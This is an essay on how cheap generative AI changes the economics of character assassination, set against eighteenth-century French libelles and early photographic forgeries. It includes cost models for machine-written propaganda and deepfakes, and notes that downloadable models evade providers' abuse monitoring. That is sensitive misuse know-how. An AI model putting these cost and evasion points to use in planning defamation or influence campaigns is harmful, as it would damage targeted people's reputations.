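# Cheap Synthetic Media and the Economics of Character Assassination

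## Character assassination and the test for a change in its economics

Character assassination, the deliberate destruction of a person's reputation, goes back to antiquity. The sixth-century Byzantine historian Procopius praised the emperor Justinian in his official histories and smeared him in a secret one. During the papal election of 1522, Pietro Aretino wrote sonnets abusing every candidate except the one his Medici patrons favoured, and pasted them on a statue in Rome. The historian Robert Darnton tells both stories in *The True History of Fake News*, an essay for The New York Review of Books. Eighteenth-century France had a busy illegal trade in books about the vices of kings and ministers. Generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, voices and video on request, now lets people with no training in writing or forgery produce such attacks.

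AI might only speed up attacks that people would have made anyway, or it might lead to attacks that nobody used to find worth the trouble. The French trade is a good case for telling these apart because its police and ministry files survive, and historians know a fair amount about what the attackers spent, earned and risked.

### Criticism, satire and true exposure

Icks, Shiraev and colleagues (2020), in *Character assassination*, set two conditions for the term. The attacker must intend the damage, which excludes a politician who ruins his own reputation by speaking near a microphone he thought was off. The attack must also address an audience, which excludes a private insult. Whether the attack is true does not matter, because on their account it works whenever enough people believe it. Keohane, Icks and colleagues (2025), in *Character assassination in politics*, therefore count it as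 character assassination when a dissident hands out flyers exposing a dictator's crimes, though they concede that people would probably not call it that in ordinary speech.

Such a wide definition is useful to scholars comparing Roman invective with campaign advertising, but less useful for studying threats, because it counts both a reporter who documents a minister's bribes and a forger who invents them as character assassins. Here, the term more narrowly means a deliberate attempt to destroy a person's reputation with false, distorted or selectively true claims. Failed attempts count, because attackers must decide whether to go ahead before they know the result.

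Criticism differs from character assassination in its aim. Shiraev, Samoilenko and colleagues, in *Glossary of terms related to Character Assassination*, describe criticism as voicing the flaws one sees in a person, group, product or action, with good intentions or bad. A harsh review of a minister's budget need not destroy the minister's reputation.

Satire is harder to classify. Icks and colleagues list ridicule among seven methods of character assassination and give the example of British cartoons that showed Napoleon as a toy soldier. But those cartoons exaggerated openly, and viewers did not take them literally. Satire becomes character assassination when the joke carries a false accusation that the audience is meant to take as fact.

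The hardest case is a true secret that someone publishes out of malice. James Thomson Callender, a Scottish pamphleteer who fled to the United States in 1793, spent the late 1790s attacking the Federalist party, and Thomas Jefferson, its chief opponent, helped him with money and work. Monticello's *James Thomson Callender* says that he came out of jail in 1801 expecting President Jefferson to make him postmaster of Richmond, Virginia, but Jefferson did not. International Printing Museum's *Five Things You Never Knew About the Declaration of Independence* reports that Callender promised "ten thousand fold vengeance". From 1 September 1802 he published newspaper articles alleging that Jefferson had several children by Sally Hemings, a woman whom Jefferson held in slavery. His evidence was local talk. In *The President, Again*, he wrote that everyone around Charlottesville believed the story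 and that there were "not a few who know it".

The allegations about Jefferson and Sally Hemings were true. *Monticello Affirms Thomas Jefferson Fathered Children with Sally Hemings* (Thomas Jefferson Foundation, 2018) called the paternity a settled historical matter. A 1998 DNA study found that male-line descendants of Hemings's son Eston shared a Y-chromosome type with Jefferson's male line, and Jefferson's travel records put him at Monticello around the likely conception dates of all six of her documented children.

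Callender meets both conditions that Icks and colleagues set, and he left unusually plain evidence of his spite. Spite explains why and when he printed the story, but an honest reporter could have printed the same central claim. On the narrower definition, the Hemings story is a true exposure made from a bad motive. It would count as character assassination only where Callender embellished it or left out something that would have changed a reader's judgement.

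However, an attacker's calculation is much the same whether the claim is true or false. A true secret doesn't have to be invented and may be harder to rebut. It also carries less legal risk, since common law courts seldom punish a libel if the words are true, as Shiraev and colleagues note.

### Libelles and other scurrilous print

Scurrilous print is printed matter sold or circulated to defame people, such as pamphlets, secret lives, gossip paragraphs and satirical prints. Historians have most closely studied the libelle, a French pamphlet or book of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries that attacked the private life of a public figure. Its author was called a libelliste. In *The Devil in the Holy Water*, Darnton (2007) describes trying to find out which illegal books French readers bought in the twenty years before the Revolution of 1789. He was surprised to find that they bought libelles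 in enormous numbers, along with works by Voltaire and Rousseau.

Libelles took several forms. A secret life was a slanderous biography, usually with a title beginning *Vie privée* or *Vie secrète*, such as the *Vie privée de Louis XV* (1781). A scandal chronicle (*chronique scandaleuse*) compiled items from handwritten newsletters. Short pamphlets dealt with a single scandal. *Les Amours de Charlot et Toinette* (1779), for example, was a poem about an affair between Marie-Antoinette and her husband's younger brother.

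Libelles were built from anecdotes, normally a paragraph long, which libellistes freely stole from one another. Darnton holds that they always chose stories with a grain of truth, because pure fiction would not have worked. But a reviewer of his later book on the subject, writing in The New York Review of Books, finds that much of one famous libelle was plain falsehood and innuendo that could not be confirmed, mixed with enough inside knowledge to worry the people in it.

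That libelle was *Le Gazetier cuirassé* ("The Iron-Plated Gazetteer"), which Charles Théveneau de Morande published from London in 1771. Its preface warned readers that some of the news was likely at best and some was obviously false, and left them to work out which. One footnote read, in full, "Half of this article is true." The book disguised its victims' names with initials and riddles and included a key. Darnton has identified five editions before 1789, and the book ranked fifty-third among 720 titles in his sample of French booksellers' demand for illegal literature.

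In *A Touchy Lot*, Hunt calls the men who wrote these books "an unsavoury lot": bankrupts, extortionists, defrocked priests, police spies who had changed sides. Many had fallen from careers in medicine, law or the church, and literary scandal promised them quick money. Anne-Gédéon Lafite, marquis de Pelleport, was a nobleman discharged from two regiments. He taught, did hack writing, abandoned his family and went to London, where he wrote *Le Diable dans un bénitier* (1783), a libelle about the French police agents sent to silence libellistes. Much of what survives about such people comes from libelles they wrote against each other and should be read with caution, although Darnton reports that documents in the police and foreign ministry archives support nearly every detail of the London story.

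London suited them because English law protected the press and the French police had no powers there. They could gather at a French bookshop in St James's Street. In France, booksellers kept forbidden titles under the counter for customers who knew to ask, and peddlers carried the titles further afield.

The readership changed a good deal over twenty years. To enjoy Morande's frontispiece in 1771 a reader needed Latin, some mythology and a working knowledge of court gossip. The *Vie secrète de Pierre Manuel* of 1793 was 63 pages of cheap paper with no riddles and no jokes. It denounced a revolutionary politician to the common people of Paris, and Manuel went to the guillotine that November. Darnton has found 38 such "private lives" from the years 1789 to 1800. Printers made the playful book and the murderous one on the same kind of hand press, so the difference between them came from politics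 and from the new public. (How much libelles did to bring down the monarchy is another matter, on which Darnton gives them a large part and the historian Simon Burrows a small one.)

The equivalent trade in London went on more or less in the open. The city had ten daily newspapers in 1788 and seventeen that came out less often. "Paragraph men" collected gossip in coffee houses and wrote it up in a few sentences for the printers. Some did it for pay, while others only wanted to sway opinion for or against a public figure, a play or a book.

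### Synthetic media, deepfakes and cheapfakes

Synthetic media is text, images, audio or video that generative AI produces. A deepfake is synthetic images, audio or video that depicts a real person saying or doing something they did not. A chatbot's written account of someone's secret life is therefore synthetic media but not a deepfake, even though it is the closest modern relative of the libelle.

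The word "deepfake" took hold after November 2017, when the first widely known amateur face-swap videos appeared, according to *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* by Britt Paris and Joan Donovan. The EU's AI Act uses the term more broadly. DLA Piper (2026) explains that it covers AI-made or AI-altered images, audio and video if they resemble real people, places, things, organisations or events and could pass for genuine. A convincing AI-made video of an explosion at a real refinery would therefore qualify. Since 2 August 2026, people who deploy such material have had to disclose that AI made or altered it, though the law firm Philip Lee describes an exception for satirical and artistic work.

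The boundaries of the definition remain unclear. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) presents the complaint that the definition leaves too much scope, citing the "best take" feature on Google's phones, which can swap a better expression into a group photograph. The narrower sense is enough for character assassination, since the target of such an attack is always a person.

Cheapfakes are misleading media made by cropping, slowing, splicing or false captioning, none of which needs AI. Paris and Donovan (2019) coined the term in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*. In a well-known case, someone slowed down a video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi to make her seem drunk. One version went viral in May 2019 and another circulated in August 2020. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake* entry cites reporting by the broadcaster NPR that such tricks worked well enough to keep deepfakes largely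 out of the 2020 presidential election, because few people would pay for machine learning when basic photo editing would do.

The name "cheapfake" reflects the prices of that period. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, observes that prompts, templates and ready-made services now do work that used to require video editors, graphic designers and voice actors. It is now unclear whether AI or a crude edit is the cheaper way to create a given scandal.

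### Faster attacks or new ones

Those who see continuity have considerable evidence. Paris and Donovan trace decades of audiovisual manipulation and conclude that deepfakes are "no new threat to democracy". They argue that deception never required advanced tools and that new media mainly reopen the contest over who has the authority to interpret evidence. Hunt makes a similar point about content, asking how different the charges of lesbianism and Machiavellian scheming against Hillary Clinton are from those against Marie-Antoinette two centuries earlier. On this view, synthetic media lets the same attackers hit the same targets for the same reasons, only faster.

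Ferrara takes the other side. He grants that fraud, propaganda and defamation are far older than AI, but argues that AI has changed their "economics and operational feasibility". Cheap production lets more people attack, shortens the time between wanting to attack and doing so, and lets an attacker try version after version until one looks right to the audience. If so, attacks that were not worth making become worth making, or the sums paid over scandal rise or fall.

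His cases do not settle whether the economics of character assassination have changed. They include a fake video meeting that led an employee in Hong Kong to transfer large sums, robocalls in a politician's voice before the New Hampshire primary, and AI-written expense receipts. The closest to character assassination is a wave of sexual deepfakes of a high-profile public figure in early 2024, but famous people such as Marie-Antoinette attracted obscene fabrications long before AI. Evidence of a change would have to include victims whom nobody would have bothered to attack when fabrications cost more.

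Icks and colleagues write that technology determines the "speed and scope" of character attacks. AI would be a new kind of threat only if it changed the scope, meaning which attacks happen, and not just the speed, meaning when they happen.

### The entry condition

Whether an attack is worth making depends on a sum that the attacker may do carefully or hardly at all. The entry condition is the rule that an attack pays only when its expected gain exceeds the cost of making it, the cost of spreading it and the expected penalty together. In symbols:

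net gain = n(bv − c) − F − qL

Here n is the number of people the attack reaches, b the share of them who believe it, and v what the attacker gains from each believer. The gain can be something other than money, such as votes for a political rival or, in Callender's case, revenge.

The distribution cost, c, is the cost of showing the attack to each additional person. If readers buy their copies, as readers of libelles did, the price reduces c and can make it negative. A libelliste could therefore profit from readers who enjoyed the book but believed none of it. The fabrication cost, F, is the cost of inventing the scandal and producing the first copy, including any forged evidence.

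The last two symbols, q and L, are the probability and size of the punishment, and their product is the expected penalty. Punishment can also come from outside the courts. A court sentenced Callender to nine months in jail and a $200 fine for a pamphlet against the Federalists, and in December 1802 his own former defence lawyer, George Hay, beat him for threatening to publish stories about Hay. Ferrara advises policymakers to change the same quantities by making attacks costly, raising the probability of attribution and sanction, and reducing the payoff.

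The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. In every row, one in five people reached believes the story (b = 0.2), each believer is worth 5 to the attacker, and reaching each person costs 0.5. The attacker therefore gains 0.5 per person reached, before subtracting the costs of fabrication and risk.

| Target | People reached (n) | Fabrication cost (F) | Expected penalty (qL) | Net gain |
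|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | +3,000 |
| Famous | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | +3,990 |
| Obscure | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | −1,900 |
| Obscure | 200 | 10 | 1,000 | −910 |
| Obscure | 200 | 1,000 | 20 | −920 |
| Obscure | 200 | 10 | 20 | +70 |

Cutting the fabrication cost by 99 per cent saves the famous target's attacker 990 and perhaps leads to earlier publication, but that attack was going to happen anyway. The obscure target stays safe after the same cut, because the expected penalty alone is ten times what 200 people could ever be worth. Attacking the obscure target becomes profitable only if the penalty falls as well, for example because the attacker is anonymous or the victim cannot afford a lawyer, and even then the profit is small. A lower penalty without cheap fabrication would not have made the attack profitable either.

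By the same arithmetic, an attack is worthwhile only if its audience is at least (F + qL) divided by (bv − c). At the old prices that is 4,000 people. Cheap fabrication lowers it to 2,020, and adding a low penalty lowers it to 60. Cheap fabrication alone therefore makes it worthwhile to attack people whose scandals would interest between about 2,000 and 4,000 others. Even free fabrication could not lower the threshold below 2,000 while the penalty stayed at 1,000. The number of new attacks that cheap fabrication alone creates depends on how many people fall in that range, and could be zero.

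The formula treats its terms as independent, but they are not. Better forged evidence costs more and should convince more people, so F and b tend to rise together. b may also fall for everyone once the public knows how easy forgery has become. People would then doubt real evidence too, which gives the guilty a liar's dividend, the ability to dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. The formula also needs a separate term for suppression fees, money paid to stop an attack from being published, because they let an attacker earn something with no readers.

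The following sections cover, in order, F, c, b, and the choice of target, which sets n and v. They then cover suppression fees, the expected penalty, and the time a rebuttal takes to arrive, which is implicit in b.

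## What it costs to fabricate a scandal

To bring out a libelle, a printer needed a writer, a compositor to set the type by hand, a pressman and some paper. Few printers of the period left accounts detailed enough to show what these cost. The best records come from the Société typographique de Neuchâtel, a Swiss firm founded in 1769 that specialised in reprinting successful books. Darnton, Rychner and Schlup (2002), in *L'édition neuchâteloise au siècle des Lumières*, describe its archive as one of the few publishers' archives in eighteenth-century Europe to survive almost intact. It holds about 25,000 letters, weekly records of what the compositors and pressmen earned, and a notebook recording the paper used for each title.

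### The price of a pamphlet

Paper was the largest cost. In *"What is the History of Books?" Revisited*, Darnton (2007) found from the firm's account books that paper made up half the cost of an ordinary octavo (a book made from sheets folded three times, giving sixteen pages per sheet) in a run of 1,000 copies. Paper made up three-quarters of the cost of the *Encyclopédie*, a far bigger work. Burrows, Falk and colleagues, in *Stationers, Papetiers and the Supply Networks of a Swiss Publisher*, put the price of the firm's usual paper at between 6 livres 5 sous and 7 livres a ream (about 500 sheets). A livre was 20 sous, and a skilled worker in 1789 earned roughly 32 sous a day.

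These figures give a rough price for a short libelle. The *Vie secrète de Pierre Manuel*, a 1793 attack on a revolutionary politician, had 63 octavo pages. Darnton describes it as eight half-sheet gatherings, so each copy used four sheets. A thousand copies would have needed 4,000 sheets, or eight reams, at a cost of 50 to 56 livres. If paper was half the total, the thousand copies would have cost 100 to 112 livres, or about 2 sous each. The total was equal to between 60 and 70 days' pay for a skilled worker. This estimate is for a pamphlet of the same size printed in Neuchâtel before the Revolution. The real one came out in Paris, on flimsier paper, after several years of revolutionary inflation.

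| Item | Cost for 1,000 copies of a 63-page pamphlet | Does it grow with the number of copies? |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 50 to 56 livres | Yes |
| Presswork and typesetting | 50 to 56 livres together | Presswork does, typesetting does not |
| Writer | Cash, free copies or nothing | No |

Most of this money paid for distribution. The compositor set the type once, however many copies followed, but every extra copy took another four sheets, worth about one sou, and more work at the press. Only the typesetting, the writer and the paper for a single copy are fabrication costs. Typesetting and presswork together cost 50 to 56 livres, so typesetting alone must have cost less. A printer could therefore produce the first copy of a new scandal for at most about a month of a skilled worker's pay, plus whatever he paid the writer.

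Neuchâtel mostly printed respectable-looking books, and a libelle on bad paper might have had a different balance of costs. *The Golden Compasses*, a history of the Plantin printing house in Antwerp, suggests that the difference was small. Wages took a larger share when the paper was poor and the run short, but paper still nearly always cost more than wages. Authors' fees were always small beside both. Bibliopolis' *Financing, print-runs and prices*, on the Dutch book trade from 1830 to 1910, describes paper as still the main cost at first, with the author's fee becoming significant only later.

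### Writers and their material

Eighteenth-century authors usually received a single cash payment or some printed copies, "if they got anything at all", as Darnton puts it. Royalties did not exist. Some authors made up for this by selling the same manuscript to two or three publishers under different titles. Before he became a politician, Manuel lived in a room in a Paris printing shop and earned his keep by correcting proofs, dealing with the peddlers and writing the occasional libelle. This account comes from the *Vie secrète*, whose author wanted him guillotined, but it is plausible given how other authors lived.

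Writers could work for so little partly because they did not have to invent much. A libelliste could copy anecdotes and join them with a few linking phrases, which he could leave out of a scandal chronicle. *La Chronique scandaleuse* grew from one volume in 1783 to five by 1791, and Darnton found that much of the new material came from other books, including an exposé that Manuel had compiled. Libellistes also exaggerated small incidents.

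The *Vie secrète de Pierre Manuel* was produced in a hurry. Darnton attributes it to Robespierre's propagandists, who published several anonymous biographies in 1793 and 1794, most with the same printer's address, each attacking a different politician. A note on the last page says that Manuel has just been arrested. Somebody glued in an existing portrait of the kind that peddlers sold in the street. It shows Manuel looking dignified in a deputy's sash, with a verse underneath in which he confesses to pillaging altars and betraying the state. A real image with a slanderous caption would now be classed as a cheapfake.

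Fresh information about the victim was harder to get. In *Le Gazetier cuirassé* Morande hinted at secret informants in Versailles, and a later pamphlet named one of them as a "dame de Courcelles" who sent him gossip in clandestine letters. Manuel had an even better source in the police archives, which he could search as an official of the Paris Commune, and he filled two volumes with extracts. A libelliste without such sources had to reuse what others had already printed. No account book records what this research cost, but fresh information was probably the hardest thing to obtain for a good written libelle.

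### Forged pictures before AI

Illustration raised the price of print, and copper engravings were generally expensive, according to Bibliopolis. An engraving was also poor evidence, since everyone knew an artist had drawn it. A photograph could pass for a record of a real event, but forging one took skill.

*These manipulated photos are the original political deepfakes* (Djangi, 2024) explains that darkroom workers could expose a negative twice or combine pieces cut from several negatives. One famous photograph shows General Ulysses S. Grant on horseback in a military camp at City Point, Virginia. Its maker, working around 1902, took Grant's head from an 1864 portrait, the horse and body from a photograph of another general, and the background from a third picture. Nobody at the Library of Congress seems to have doubted it until 2007, when a reading room assistant refiling the print thought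 something looked wrong. In the Soviet Union under Stalin, the art departments of official newspapers and journals did most of the retouching, which suggests how much labour it took. Both examples were meant to flatter a leader, although the Soviet retouchers also removed people who had fallen from favour.

In early 1862, photographs that seemed to show Maria Sophia, the exiled queen of the Two Sicilies, naked began to circulate in Rome, and copies went to royal courts abroad. She was the wife of Francis II, the kingdom's last king, and was admired across Europe for her courage during the siege of Gaeta, where the kingdom made its final stand. The couple had gone into exile in Rome, which the pope still ruled. A Roman couple, Antonio Diotallevi and Costanza Vaccari, had made the pictures by putting the queen's face, taken from an existing portrait, on the body of another woman who had posed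 nude. The papal police arrested them, and Vaccari confessed. She said supporters of Italian unification had commissioned the pictures, but her claim may be unreliable because it suited the pope's police.

Vaccari and Diotallevi needed a camera, a darkroom, a portrait from a usable angle, a model willing to undress and enough practice to hide the join, whereas a libelliste needed only a pen and a few books by other people. Photographic forgery also required accomplices, any of whom could talk, so forgeries that were harder to make tended to carry a higher expected penalty.

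Software could fabricate compromising images before the current wave of generative AI. The 2019 app DeepNude turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes without a human model, a darkroom or any skill. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, notes that the app ran on a lightweight AI model that needed no special hardware, and that copies are still in circulation.

### A cost model for machine-written posts

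Economists wrote little about the cost of AI-written attacks until the 2020s. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, knew of only one earlier public cost model, which dealt mainly with deepfaked images and audio. Musser's model covers short text posts on social media by propagandists who run many fake accounts.

Musser's estimate starts with the cost of a post written by a person. If a writer earns w dollars an hour and produces L posts an hour, each post costs w/L. Press reports on Russian propaganda outfits give an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, and the job advertisements and budgets they describe imply pay of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour. A post therefore costs between $0.06 and $1.91. Musser treated every value in each range as equally likely and got an average of $0.44.

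The only running cost of a fully automated campaign is inference, the computing needed to generate each post. Musser estimated this at between $0.0006 and $0.024 per post. Automation therefore always has the lowest running costs, and each dollar spent on setting up the model is recovered after about 2.33 posts. A propagandist who spent $600 adapting a free model would recover the money after about 1,400 posts.

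But the models of 2023 made too many mistakes to run unwatched, so Musser thought it more realistic to have a person check each post before it went out. Two more quantities are needed. The first, α, is how many times faster a person can check a post than write one. The other, p, is the share of the model's posts that are usable. Checking one post costs w/(αL) in wages, and the propagandist has to generate and check 1/p posts on average to get one good one. The model saves money whenever

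(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

Suppose checking a post is five times faster than writing one (α = 5), half the generated posts are usable (p = 0.5), computing costs $0.01 per post (IC) and a human post costs $0.44. Checking then costs $0.088 per post, or $0.098 with computing. Because half the posts are discarded, each usable one costs $0.196, 55 per cent less than a human post. With the other assumptions unchanged, the model would break even if about 22 per cent of its posts were usable.

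Musser ran the calculation 10,000 times with randomly drawn values, including an α between 2 and 10. On average, the model saved money once about 25 per cent of its posts were usable. A highly reliable model saved up to 70 per cent. With 75 per cent of posts usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

The 25 per cent threshold is more reliable than the dollar amounts. IC is tiny beside wages, so the condition is close to α > 1/p, which doesn't depend on the wage. α is still uncertain, because Musser had to borrow it from studies of programmers using AI assistants. The dollar savings depend directly on Russian pay and output, for which the evidence is a handful of news reports.

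AI companies could try to raise the cost again by monitoring for abuse and closing accounts, but Musser found that this works badly once people can download a decent model and run it themselves. If the downloadable model performs 90 per cent as well as the monitored one, and both produce usable posts more than half the time, even the best possible monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign, or under 2.5 cents a post. If monitoring added more than that, the propagandist would switch to the downloadable model.

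Musser had governments in mind, and the savings would matter much less to someone with a grudge against one person. A hundred abusive posts would cost $44 to commission by hand and about $20 with the model in the example. Few people deterred by a price of $44 would go ahead at $20.

### Prices since 2023

Text has become much cheaper to generate. Puri reports that in early 2023 OpenAI charged $120 for a million tokens from its GPT-4 model. Tokens are word fragments, and a hundred of them make about 75 English words. GPT-4.1, which did about as well on many tests, cost $8 for the same amount. If the *Vie secrète* had 250 words on each of its 63 pages, a text of that length would take about 21,000 tokens, which would have cost about $2.50 at the old price and 17 cents at the new one.

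In Musser's formula, however, the fall makes little difference. Cutting IC to a fifteenth in the worked example lowers the cost of a usable post only from 19.6 cents to 17.7, because nearly all of that cost is the checker's wage. Doing without the checker would save more.

Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether propaganda could be produced automatically on ordinary hardware. Four small models wrote 11,520 replies to 180 discussion threads from a Reddit debating forum while playing eight characters, such as a sarcastic far-right user and an empathetic moderate. A separate run of one of the models then graded each reply ten times for style, tone and political stance, with no human raters. The replies stayed in character well enough for Olejnik to conclude that small groups could fully automate the production of propaganda.

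If a model did all the checking in the worked example, there would be no wage to pay. Even if each scoring pass cost as much as writing the post, a usable post would come to about 1.5 cents at the lower price. But Olejnik measured whether replies matched a character description, not whether they convinced anybody. The grader was also a language model, which may share the blind spots of the models that wrote the replies. These limits hardly matter to a campaign that depends on volume. A person who wants to ruin one reputation is likely to read the text before publishing it, which takes little time.

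Cloned voices and fake video used to be much more expensive to make. The man who cloned President Biden's voice for the New Hampshire robocall of January 2024 said it took him less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. In October 2025, OpenAI began selling developers access to its Sora 2 video model at ten cents a second for the basic version, so a minute of footage cost $6 and ten attempts at it cost $60. OpenAI restricts the use of real people's faces, though, so an attacker might have to use a model without such limits.

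Puri's estimates apply to an attacker who downloads a model and runs it privately. Puri broke down past cases of disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes into the texts, images and recordings each required, then measured the computing power needed to generate them with small open models. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer-grade hardware. Ten Nvidia V100 chips, an older type of data-centre processor, would have covered the highest estimate for every campaign, and Puri put the price of such a set on eBay at "mere thousands of dollars". The owner can reuse the machine, so each additional forgery requires little more than electricity and time.

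These estimates cover only computing power, not the attacker's labour. Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models this small are good enough for all the campaigns. But small models are improving quickly. The model size needed to reach a given score on standard tests fell about tenfold in a year.

### How much of the cost has collapsed

Ferrara calls the change a "cost collapse" and argues that it matters partly because of its effect on evidence. He points out that courts, banks and newspapers have long treated some kinds of proof as informative because they were costly to fake. A familiar voice on the telephone was good evidence as long as few people could imitate it.

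The claim that fabrication costs have collapsed is weak for written attacks, because text was never the expensive part. A libelliste who copied his anecdotes and worked for his lodging cost almost nothing, so cutting the cost to 17 cents removes an obstacle that had stopped hardly anyone. AI does save attackers time, and it lets people attack who cannot write well or cannot write in the victim's language. But eighteenth-century Paris and London had many writers who needed work, and anyone with a little money could hire one.

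The case is much stronger for pictures, voices and video. A person who wanted a convincing nude photograph of an enemy in 1862 had to be a photographer or to find one who would risk prison. Now the same person needs a few pictures of the victim and an app, and no accomplice. Because retries are cheap, the model doesn't even need to be reliable. (Whether audiences believe such forgeries is a separate question.)

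Synthetic media no longer takes skill to make, and that probably matters more than its lower price. Musser observed that deepfakes remained a minor part of Russian influence operations for years after the technology existed, though analysts had predicted a wave of them. AI-generated images became common in disinformation only when anyone could make one by typing a description. The Russian state could have afforded the older tools, and Musser thinks ease of use influences propagandists more than capability does. If that is right, falling prices are a poor guide to how many attacks to expect, and the release of a simple app is a better one.

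Research on the victim has also become cheaper, which may matter most for people who are not famous. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, studied how much information about a person an AI model needs to write them a personalised scam email. They collected 3,268 public posts from 200 Instagram accounts and measured how much information each post added. Most of it came from the first few posts, and there was almost nothing new by the tenth. They concluded that 10 to 15 posts are enough. A libelliste would have needed an acquaintance of the victim to learn as much about an ordinary person's friends, travels and habits.

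A model given fifteen of a victim's public posts can make an invented story fit the person's real life, with the right town and employer. But public posts seldom contain secrets, so the model cannot find out whether the person takes bribes unless the evidence is already online. An attacker who wants the sort of gossip that Morande got from Versailles still needs an informant, a leak or access to private files.

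## What it costs to reach an audience

Most of the money spent on a printed libelle paid for copies, which then had to reach readers in France, where selling them was a crime. Before 1789 many of the presses were outside the country, in Switzerland, the Low Countries or London, so their books also had to cross a guarded border.

### Over the border

Books travelled as loose sheets, which made them easy to hide. The New York Review of Books, reviewing Darnton's *The Forbidden Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France*, describes a trick called "larding", in which a shipper slipped the sheets of a banned book between those of a respectable one. One retailer asked the Neuchâtel firm to lard *Fanny Hill* with the Gospel. The authorities could brand a porter caught with illegal books and send him to the galleys, and the bookseller who employed him could end up in the Bastille. Booksellers who wanted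 to avoid the risk paid an "insurer", who ran his own team of smugglers. When publishers swapped stock, they valued a sheet of a banned book above an ordinary sheet to allow for the danger.

Freight was slow and unpredictable. Darnton's *What Is the History of Books?* follows an order that Isaac-Pierre Rigaud, a bookseller in Montpellier, placed with Neuchâtel in August 1770 for thirty sets of a nine-volume work by Voltaire. The direct route through Lyon was cheap, but inspectors there checked the crates, so Rigaud chose a longer route over the Alps to Nice and on to Marseille. Shippers quoted 13 livres 8 sous per hundredweight as far as Nice, which proved far too low. The first volumes took more than three months to arrive, and by then rival shops were selling another edition. Before the order was complete, the French government put a tax of 60 livres per hundredweight on imported books,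 which it later cut to 26.

Suppose a Swiss firm had sent France a thousand copies of a four-sheet pamphlet, the length of the *Vie secrète de Pierre Manuel*. If a ream weighed about 20 pounds, the eight reams would have weighed 160 pounds. Freight to Nice at the quoted rate would have come to about 21 livres, or less than half a sou a copy. The tax at its highest would have added 96 livres, more than four times the freight and nearly as much as it cost to print the edition. Smugglers could avoid the tax, but they charged for the risk.

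The state could also block a publisher's route to readers. Burrows (2017), in *Forgotten Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France*, finds from the Neuchâtel accounts that measures of 1777 and 1783 shut out pirated and libertine books. Darnton (2012), in *Review of The French Book Trade in Enlightenment Europe, 1769-1794*, disputes much of Burrows's method but agrees that the measures of June 1783 virtually closed the French market to Swiss publishers. Curran (2013), in *Beyond the Forbidden Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France*, reports that the Neuchâtel firm sold 13,601 copies of Voltaire's works in the 1770s and 1,954 in the 1780s, though its own financial trouble probably explains some of the fall.

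Inside France, people at every level of the book trade handled illegal books. A woman in Montpellier known as "the students' mother" kept forbidden titles under a bed until the town's established booksellers arranged a raid on her. Those same booksellers were competing for shipments of Voltaire, which were also illegal.

Scandal also spread without printing. A review of Darnton's *The Devil in the Holy Water* in The New York Review of Books describes gossip that began in coffee houses, salons and parks. Because the police listened there, people wrote stories on scraps of paper and passed them on by hand. Darnton pieced together scraps that survive in the police archives and found that they closely resemble the paragraphs in printed libelles. Copying out a story took only a few minutes and telling it took less, so people who bought a libelle often paid for stories that others had already heard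 for free.

After the fall of the Bastille, few controls were left to evade, and peddlers openly sold pamphlets and portraits of politicians in the streets of Paris. The attack on Manuel seems to have been made for that trade.

### Who could buy a libelle and follow it

The Manuel pamphlet would have cost about 2 sous a copy to print at Neuchâtel prices. Even if a peddler charged 10 sous, a copy would have cost less than a third of a skilled worker's daily pay. *Le Gazetier cuirassé* was more than twice as long, and its French buyers also had to pay for smuggling, so it must have cost much more.

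Many working people owned books. Burrows cites studies of the inventories that notaries drew up after a death. By 1780, about 35 per cent of inventories for Parisian labourers and 40 per cent of those for domestic servants listed books. Among peasants in the Franche-Comté, near the Swiss border, the figure was about 6 per cent, and many of the households with books owned only religious works.

A libelle could be harder to understand than to afford. In the frontispiece of *Le Gazetier cuirassé*, a barrel under the initials "DB" stood for Madame du Barry, the king's mistress, because *baril*, with its silent l, sounded like "Barry". Novels about real people in disguise were puzzles too. Peddlers sold separate keys to them, and some readers wrote their own. At the back of Darnton's copy of *Le Diable dans un bénitier*, an eighteenth-century reader wrote a key that gets most of the names right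 but identifies the iron-plated gazetteer, who was Morande, as the playwright Beaumarchais. A disguised attack could therefore damage the wrong person. It also reached fewer people than the number of copies suggests, since readers who did not recognize the target could not think worse of him.

### What booksellers' orders can show

Nobody knows how many people read any particular libelle. The closest substitute is Darnton's ranking of 720 illegal works by the number of copies French booksellers ordered from Neuchâtel. *Le Gazetier cuirassé* came fifty-third. Another libelle, the *Anecdotes sur Mme la comtesse du Barry*, came second, behind a utopian novel by Louis-Sébastien Mercier. Darnton found that his results generally agreed with evidence from police raids on bookshops, customs seizures and catalogues of forbidden books.

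However, orders did not always lead to sales. Booksellers ordered Morande's 1771 book often enough to put it fifty-third on the list, but Curran reports that the Neuchâtel firm they ordered from did not handle any copies until 31 May 1790, when another local dealer supplied five.

Burrows thinks this sort of gap undermines the ranking, which assumes that the firm could supply whatever its customers wanted. He argues that experienced dealers knew it could not and mostly ordered from its catalogues, so their orders partly reflect what it advertised. Bruzard de Mauvelain, a dealer in taboo books, ordered two libelles that nobody had written, one about Marie-Antoinette and one about the foreign minister. The firm's location also affected what it sold. Burrows and Curran calculate in *How Swiss was the Société Typographique de Neuchâtel?* that over 75 per cent of the copies it sold were Swiss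 editions. Just over 0.5 per cent came from London, where Morande worked.

Darnton replies that sales records are a worse guide to taste than orders, because they show only what the firm had in stock. The firm's best-seller across Europe was a 72-page pamphlet it had printed for a man involved in a Geneva court case. Darnton counted orders only from regular French customers whose letters he could also read, and he claims to have measured demand for forbidden books in France, not the whole book trade.

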